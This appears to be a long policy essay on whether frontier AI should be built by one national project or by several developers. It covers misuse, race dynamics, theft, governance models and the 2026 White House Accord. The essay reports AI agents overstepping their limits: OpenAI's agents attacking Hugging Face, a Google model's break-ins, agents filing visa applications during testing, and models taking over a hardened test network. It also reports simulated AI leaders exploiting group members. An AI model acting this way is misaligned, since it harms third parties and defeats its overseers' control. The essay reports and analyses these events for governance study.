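Public evidence on biology is older and thinner. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable in biology as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. That version answered written questions well, including questions about practical know-how, but was far worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already performed at or near the same level, and concluded that its release would add little new risk.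 That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one published, the public can get a very dangerous model through small steps that each looked acceptable.

### Why five developers are not the same as everyone

Supporters of distributed development can accept all of this and still object that the evidence is mostly about open release. A closed developer can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban customers, fix failed safeguards, and withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. By this measure, five government-vetted developers are much closer to a single project than to a world where anyone can download the model.

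Merging the American developers wouldn't stop Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek from publishing open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones. So at present, the number of American developers mainly affects the risk of misuse in the months before an open model catches up.

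Those months still matter, and a single project might make them longer. Open developers can train their models on the answers that closed models give, a method called distillation, but they could not do this with a project that sold nothing to the public. Such a project might also hold dangerous capabilities back from sale for years, if open developers could not build them on their own. The objection is therefore stronger for capabilities that only a few developers can produce than for those that are spreading anyway.

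That secrecy would prevent anyone outside the project from using its AI for defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then help to stop millions of others. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue seems right about technology companies with skilled engineers, who can use a good model within hours, and Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which depend on their suppliers to do so.

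The Hugging Face case supports access to good AI more clearly than it supports having several American developers, since the model came from China. But a faction in Washington could forbid American companies to use Chinese models. If there were only one American project, those companies would then have no legal source of help against its systems except the project itself.

### One project as a target for thieves

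Theft would undo the main advantage of a single project, since stolen weights have no working safeguards. One project would have more money than any one company and probably the government's best protection, but it might also attract heavier and earlier attacks, as Forethought warned in its comparison.

A single project's size could also be a weakness. Some openings for a thief, such as separate security systems, increase with the number of projects. Others increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a single project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to enter than they were. Hadshar and Davidson think that if the government instead required strong security from several companies, the companies might well pay for it, given how much money is at stake.

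They also distinguish China from less capable thieves. China has great resources and would want the weights of a single national project more than any one company's, so centralising might not reduce its chance of stealing them. Criminals and smaller states have less skill, and stronger defences would stop more of them. Centralising is therefore more likely to reduce the number of actors who get a dangerous model than to keep it from China. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with a stolen model should give the misuse objection more weight than someone who mainly fears China.

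### When attack beats defence

The danger of wider access depends mostly on how much more a capability helps attackers than defenders. The ability to find software flaws helps both. A program's owner can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw first and fix it, so that the attacker can no longer exploit it. Defenders need time to do this, and the best closed models give them a few months' head start if developers grant them early access.

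Even so, the attacker can have the advantage in particular cases. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so a repair can become visible before the corrected browser reaches users, and anyone who studies the repair can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The answer in this case is to deliver updates faster.

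An AISI test published on 1 December shows how much AI models have improved at cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Both models took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

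However, the test included few defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI watching for intruders. A mistake in one router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but said it didn't show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the result is no evidence of whether other developers' models or safeguards are better or worse.

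Events outside the laboratory are just as hard to interpret, since a wave of disclosed software flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this may be when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. His best guess is that more people and money are now going into repairs, and he takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. He expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

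Biology looks worse for defenders. An engineered virus spreads on its own once someone releases it. Defenders have to detect it, develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and persuade people to take it. Better AI would speed up some of those steps, but manufacturing and clinical trials would still take weeks or months. Giving more people access to the model therefore helps an attacker immediately, before it helps the defenders, if it helps them at all.

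The risk of misuse could change the choice between one project and five developers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a single project has a 10 percent chance of capture over some period, and having five developers reduces that chance to 4 percent. Suppose also that each developer has a 2 percent chance of letting a dangerous capability escape, for a total of about 10 percent across the five. Choosing five developers would then lower the risk of capture by 6 percentage points but raise the risk of an escape by nearly 8.

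If an escape did a tenth of the harm of capture, five developers would clearly be better. If it did as much harm as capture, they would be better only if defenders could prevent at least a fifth of the damage. That seems likely for hacking tools, and defenders should prevent more when several companies sell them good models. Defenders might prevent much less of the damage from a virus designed to cause a pandemic, so five developers could be worse. The objection would be stronger if the developers were careless and weaker if an open-weight model with the same ability were about to appear anyway.

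A capability that dangerous is also an argument against the single project, which in this example still has a 2 percent chance of letting it out. A government strong enough to stop four developers from training models could instead ban all five from building that capability, and keep the protection against capture that comes from having rivals.

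## The objection from racing

A government could ban one dangerous capability and still leave five developers competing to build everything else first. A developer that fears losing may cut its safety tests short or start training the next model before it understands the last one. Each developer may only be responding to what it expects the others to do. A single project would have no American rival to respond to.

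### How a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

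A team that succeeds gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0 the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by rising from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution gains it only a fifth as much as that rise would.

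The teams reach a Nash equilibrium when none can do better by changing only its own level of safety. The easiest case to work out is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also loses about ε/n, because it would have won anyway one time in n and now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster when it does. The gain and the loss are equal when

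s = µ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers s, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being reckless.

If the teams all know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the less safe it is. Its level of safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five.

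With enmity at 0.5, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them would help only in very specific situations, where the new teams couldn't learn each other's capabilities. Developers in 2026 still hide their unreleased models, but they publish test scores and hire one another's staff, so the bottom row probably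 describes them better than the exception does.

The model also gives a successful AI the same value whatever the winner does with it. An AI that a chief executive uses to seize the government still counts as a success, and how much the losers mind depends only on e. The model therefore measures a harm from having rivals but leaves out the main reason for wanting them. Its percentages depend on invented quantities, and nobody knows the value of µ for frontier AI.

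### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose once and never see how the others react. Real developers can slow down, check whether their rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can react this way. Each continually chooses a speed between zero and a maximum, while safety research raises the level of capability that counts as safe. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds that level.

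In one pattern of behaviour, both firms always race. In the other, tied firms pause while their systems are only moderately above the safe level, but race once the systems are far above it, presumably because safety research would then take too long to catch up. When the danger is in a middle range, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other. Firms are more likely to hold back if the danger is greater, if safety research moves faster, or if they care more about the future. But they may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they could.

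*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes recent work which found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep holding back. Armstrong and his colleagues had found that a race is safer when competitors know less about each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because a firm in the newer models needs to know whether its rival is also holding back. If the newer models are more accurate, outside evaluators who report on each developer's progress would help against racing as well as capture.

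The same summary cites a 2026 study by Bueno de Mesquita and others, which found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. So the newer work doesn't refute the objection, but it suggests that a few developers that can observe one another might slow down without merging, and that this would be harder for ten.

Speed also harms safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers rely on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. If developers move twice as fast, they have half as long to learn from each generation before replacing it. Money can't fully make up for the lost time, because some of the research needs a system that doesn't exist yet.

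### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy around published roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading developers have usually been within months of one another, so Anthropic may seldom have to pause under the new policy.

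This is the clearest evidence for the objection, since the company had made caution part of its purpose and linked the change to its rivals. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company's share prospectus, filed in October, also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

Amodei said that Anthropic nevertheless held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and that it probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. The delay began in the same month as the change of policy, which suggests that a company may keep making cautious decisions while refusing to commit to them. However, outsiders can rely on such decisions much less than on a commitment.

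A single project might not have kept the promise either. It could have faced the same choice with China as the competitor, and a government can withdraw its own safety policy as easily as a company can.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a slower pace. Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

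He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree to limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Altman matched the first step within hours. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for binding rules, including a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

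A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own statement, which proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would cap how capable AI becomes, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow its development. Companies could still race to reach OpenAI's limit, and under the waiting period alone they could eventually exceed it.

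Estimates from the AI Futures Project suggest that one company can do little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median figures from the group's model, which the group calls highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
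| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Under the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He welcomes the waiting period but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

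### Whether companies need permission

Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Legally, they don't need it and could stop training tomorrow.

Amodei answers that one company's restraint does too little. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that collects hostile reactions, he calls six weeks a very substantial delay in the November essay because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google must have started work on them before Anthropic's delay, so they weren't a response to it, but customers who wanted something newer could use these instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes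 para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also argues that compliance can't be voluntary, because a single company that ignores safety could endanger the public.

An agreement between companies raises a separate legal problem. American antitrust law bars competitors from unreasonably restraining trade, and a joint decision to delay products could look like such a restraint. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would make buildings less safe.

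Felstead warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might block the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Felstead had argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of an investigation could also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing. That fear has not stopped all joint testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A joint pause would carry much more legal risk than joint testing because it would reduce what customers can buy.

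### Whom binding rules would favour

Sacks's main charge against Anthropic is regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He accepts that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries but thinks Anthropic exaggerates them.

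In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would be held up waiting for tests while China caught up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Support from the heads of the largest companies is a reason to ask how the rule would affect smaller ones.

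The burden on newcomers depends heavily on the kind of rule. Testing and paperwork have a large fixed cost. If they cost every developer $50 million a year, a company earning $30 billion would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on them, while a newcomer earning $200 million would spend a quarter. Amodei wants to exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would still face the whole cost once it reached the frontier, which is when it would start to be a useful check on the others.

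A waiting period could have the opposite effect. Amodei's version applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would hold back the leader first. A follower only reaching the leader's earlier level might not have to wait. The rule would therefore tend to shorten leads, which should appeal to people who want developers to check one another. Sacks's charge is plausible for licences but much weaker for a waiting period.

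Anthropic does stand to gain from looking responsible. It had listed its shares eleven days before the November essay, and they rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original pretraining date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but the company's own account is poor evidence of how much it gave up.

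Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's essay explains how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. The government already uses such power informally. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after private negotiations. A president who can slow any developer in this way can also let a loyal one pull ahead. A public rule that applied to every developer would give him less room to do so, provided he couldn't grant secret exemptions.

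### Competing to be careful

Rivals may also push one another towards safety, in what Amodei calls a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a company influences others more in this way when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

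In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts the larger claim. Anthropic's success encourages rivals to build superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate. He also notes that a company could pursue a race to the top from second place.

Rivals probably copy practices that are visible and easy to adopt more readily than ones that slow them down. A company can publish a risk report or let in some evaluators without falling behind, and it would look bad if it refused when a competitor had agreed. But if a company delays a model by six months, its rivals can take its customers instead of delaying their own models. Amodei doesn't think competition is enough either, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

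### One project against China

Merging the American developers would end the race among them but not the race with China. Supporters of a single project often want it in order to win that race, as the congressional commission that called for a new Manhattan Project did. Such a project might be less willing to slow down than companies that mainly want to sell things.

Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect superintelligence to give its first builder a decisive strategic advantage also assume the builder can control the system. They add that the winner could then shut down all other AI programmes by threat or force, and that it isn't clear the winning country would stay stable internally.

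In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. If the project succeeds, the people in charge of it will have enough power to undermine democracy at home. A government that accepts the usual argument for racing should therefore treat war, loss of control and domestic tyranny as serious possibilities, and prefer an agreement it could trust.

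A simplified game with some invented numbers shows why trust matters. Its outline comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that held back has none. If both countries race or both hold back, they have equal chances of winning. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time.

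If W is 0.3, a country gets 0.85 when both hold back and 0.82 if it races alone, so neither has a reason to race. But if the other country is already racing, it gets 0.72 by racing too and only 0.68 by holding back. Both countries holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. Once W is above 0.4, each races whatever the other does. A government convinced that the loser will be at the winner's mercy puts W close to 1, and that conviction is the one most likely to make it want a national project.

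Armstrong's model can also show how a merger could lose most of its safety benefit by raising enmity. Suppose five American developers and one Chinese developer know one another's capabilities, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5 between every pair. The chance of disaster is 72 percent. If the Americans merge and nothing else changes, it falls to 42 percent. If the merger turns the contest into a struggle between states and raises enmity to 1, it falls only to 67 percent. The model can't predict whether enmity would rise that much, and enmity had presumably begun to rise before any merger.

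These arguments also apply to companies if their governments treat them as national champions. A single project has an advantage in diplomacy, because a president who controls it can promise to stop it and then do so. With several companies, he would need a law or at least their cooperation. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. He thinks it should resume only if China seems determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, and he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland sees the short lead as a reason to pause and negotiate, since the United States could slow down for years only if China did the same.

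China would also have to believe that the Americans had stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research much harder. It also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. A classified national project would be especially hard for an adversary to check, whereas Chinese officials can already read what METR publishes about Anthropic, though it is incomplete.

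## Many developers under shared rules

China could trust an American promise to slow down only if every American developer kept it, so the developers would have to follow common rules, though they could remain separate companies. Political scientists developed the idea of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent organisations make their own decisions under shared rules, to explain how cities provide services such as water and policing.

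### Where the idea came from

By the 1950s a large American metropolitan area might contain a hundred or more cities, counties and special districts. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge the pieces into one metropolitan government, nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* that different services work best at different sizes. A water system may have to cover a whole region, while a park serves a neighbourhood. A small city can also buy services that it can't produce cheaply itself. Lakewood, near Los Angeles, became a city in 1954 and bought its policing and many other services from the county.

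Vincent Ostrom later repeated their definition of a polycentric system in *Polycentricity*, as one with "many centers of decision making which were formally independent of each other". The definition is often quoted alone, but the 1961 article added that separate governments work as a system to the extent that they take one another into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a central body such as a court to settle conflicts. A hundred cities that polluted one another's rivers and had no court to complain to would be independent without anyone governing the rivers.

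Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, spent decades studying when such systems succeed. In the early 1970s, she and her students found that small suburban police departments around Indianapolis generally served residents better than the city's large force did in similar neighbourhoods. Larger organisations did better at specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

Ostrom then turned to fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, which users can ruin by each taking too much. *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, reports that simply letting people talk to each other reduces overuse in laboratory games, although standard game theory predicts that it won't. Her large field studies of forests and of irrigation in Nepal also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage such resources better than their users.

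The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership and rules that the users had helped to write. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments also let the users organise. Many groups lacked these features, and some never organised or fell under the control of a local elite. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles to companies that use AI agents, treating them as ways to change incentives so that they favour cooperation.

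### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

The main American developers take one another into account. They compete on price, rent one another's computers and have tested one another's models. They can also sue, but that can be slow. Musk waited 27 months for a verdict on whether he had sued in time. A developer that suspected a rival of secretly training a dangerous model would have no quick way to force an investigation.

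Penalties are also badly matched to offences. In 2026 the federal government mostly relied on private pressure, and when it did punish a developer, Anthropic, it tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. New York's AI safety law is closer to the graduated penalties Ostrom found, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But $3 million is about an hour of revenue for a company earning $30 billion a year.

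Developers also can't be sure the law allows them to organise. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

The biggest difference between herders sharing a pasture and AI developers is who is harmed. Herders who overgraze lose their own grass, so they have a reason to write good rules for themselves, but a developer that releases a dangerous model may harm people who have never used it. So rules written only by developers would probably protect developers from one another better than they would protect everyone else.

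### Learning from mistakes

Independent AI developers can learn from one another's mistakes, just as a city can avoid a bad way of collecting rubbish after seeing a neighbour try it. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access on different terms, and critics could soon compare those terms.

This works only if news of a failure gets out, and Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins for seven weeks. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy, has told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, pointed to Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)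 reports that the Force is considering making such reports mandatory.

People must also survive the failure and be able to undo it. Suppose developers are looking for a safe way to run a new kind of model, each method has a one-in-three chance of working, and one failure in ten does permanent damage. If five developers each try a different method at the same time, the chance that at least one works is 87 percent, but the chance of permanent damage is 29 percent. A lone project that tried methods one at a time until one worked would face a 17 percent chance of permanent damage. The five developers could match that by taking turns and waiting for each result, but they would lose the speed of trying several methods at once.

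Shared rules could therefore be strict about the few irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that can design a virus, and leave developers free to experiment with the rest. Identifying those steps beforehand is hard. Few people would have counted a routine cybersecurity test among them before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and more capable agents might have done irreparable damage.

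### An experiment with AI agents

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) used AI agents to study whether several centres of power form by themselves and how they treat their members. In their game, an agent can work alone at a cost of 1 per round or join a group that splits that cost equally. Members let the group's leader decide for them, which costs each another 0.6 per round, so joining is worthwhile only in a group of at least three.

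A leader can also exploit members, taking 0.4 per round from each one it targets. Exploited members leave at the next opportunity, which comes every five rounds. A departure hurts the leader because fewer people share the cost, but it hurts less in a big group. Losing one member raises everyone's share by 1/6 in a group of three and by only 1/56 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving is enough to deter a leader when

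αδᴸκ / (m(m − 1)) ≥ d(1 − δᴸ)

Here κ is the shared cost, m is the size of the group, d is what the leader takes from a member each round, and L is the number of rounds before that member can leave. α is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves, and δ is the chance that the game continues after each round. With the researchers' values (κ = 1, d = 0.4, L = 5, α = 1 and δ = 0.99), the threat of leaving works in groups of up to seven, so 30 agents would need at least five groups. If members had to wait ten rounds, or noticed only half the time, the limit would fall to five members.

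The researchers then ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Half began with one leader over all the agents and half with every agent on its own. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of three to seven members existed at once. But groups kept growing past seven, sometimes to 14, and then breaking up as exploited members left.

Starting without a single leader helped a little. After the first period, leaders exploited members 42 percent of the time in simulations that began this way, compared with 53 percent in those that began with one leader. But leaders still kept 92 percent of the gains from cooperating. In the simulations that began with one leader, members ended up slightly worse off overall than if they had worked alone.

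Leaders often got away with exploiting members because they could replace the ones they lost. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than Luna, judged the same 1,988 situations and chose to exploit additional members in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations focused on finding replacements, and Luna's on the higher costs that would follow.

These results are weak evidence about how many AI developers there should be. The researchers chose the costs, and their rule allowing departed members to become eligible to return made replacement easier. One model filled every seat, they ran only five pairs of simulations, and no leader could stop members from leaving. The mechanism is still plausible for companies. A developer with more customers than it can serve loses little when one leaves, and long contracts delay the loss further.

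Better monitoring can make a large organisation safer to join. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which Chilean fishers often formed one big group when monitoring was cheap, but many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. Similarly, a country with very good inspectors might need fewer rival developers than one with poor inspectors.

### The White House Accord

The closest thing American developers have to shared rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document from 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended but didn't sign.

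Each signatory promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "almost like a constitution", but a constitution gives somebody the power to enforce it. The companies also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

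The AI accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On 3 December they met administration officials and promised to hire their auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They said only that they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

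The Accord is mainly about models that misbehave. A board committee might also catch a chief executive misusing a model, though less reliably at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board. None of the four layers covers a president's improper demand to a developer. The task force meant to build on the Accord wouldn't be a natural place to report such a demand either. Trump put all four of its leaders in their current posts. Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

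### Designs that would bind developers more tightly

Under a licensing system, several companies would continue building frontier AI, but each would need an agency's approval for training runs above a set size. The agency could withhold approval until the company had secured its weights and planned its safety tests. It would have to update the threshold as algorithms improved.

Under the plan for a single project that makes base models for other companies to adapt and sell, the project could also build AI agents for its own research, which it would need to keep improving. So although the rules would bar its staff from selling anything, they could have the strongest AI research agents in the country.

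Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project run by the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began in 1964. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company does the training and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty does not. Enforcement is also a major decision under the treaty, so a faction that controlled Washington could veto any action against itself.

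The stronger protection would be physical. Leaders of every founding member would have access to a switch that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each member would also hold part of the encrypted weights. One way to split a secret like this is to make it the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and give each holder a different point on the line. Any two holders can then find the secret together, but one alone learns nothing. However, a data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might still get the weights unless an ally shut it down first. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse to give its allies such switches.

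*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) argues for involving several governments in building AGI. If progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and the other governments in the project could resist if one turned authoritarian. The paper argues that a private company would be worse, because its AGI would by default serve its chief executive or shareholders. But Forethought isn't confident in the international proposal, and worries that such a project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The author has also become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because AI that improves its own software may bring a smaller leap than expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

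*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building shared control into AI chips. Each chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. If anyone tried to break in, a separate detection system in the case would wipe the secret keys. The second processor could block a large training run until several parties had approved it. It could also let a rival run a leader's model on the rival's own chips without being able to copy the weights, and the leader couldn't withdraw that access. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions may be less secure, and the scheme would govern only frontier AI.

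The second processor could also stop a chip that had missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months. If five parties all had to approve each update, any one of them could eventually shut down everyone's chips by refusing. A faction with a 0.1 chance of capturing each party would have a 0.41 chance of gaining that power. If approval from any three of the five were enough, the faction would need to capture three parties to force an update through or to block one, and the chance of that is under 0.01.

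The government could also buy from several developers, as the Pentagon does now. This keeps more companies in business, but the government can demand the same terms from all of them.

| Design | Who could capture it | Effect on misuse | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, such as the Accord | A president who can reward or punish the signatories; executives who choose their own auditors | Small, because it doesn't bind the least careful company | Almost none; a company that falls behind can drop its promises |
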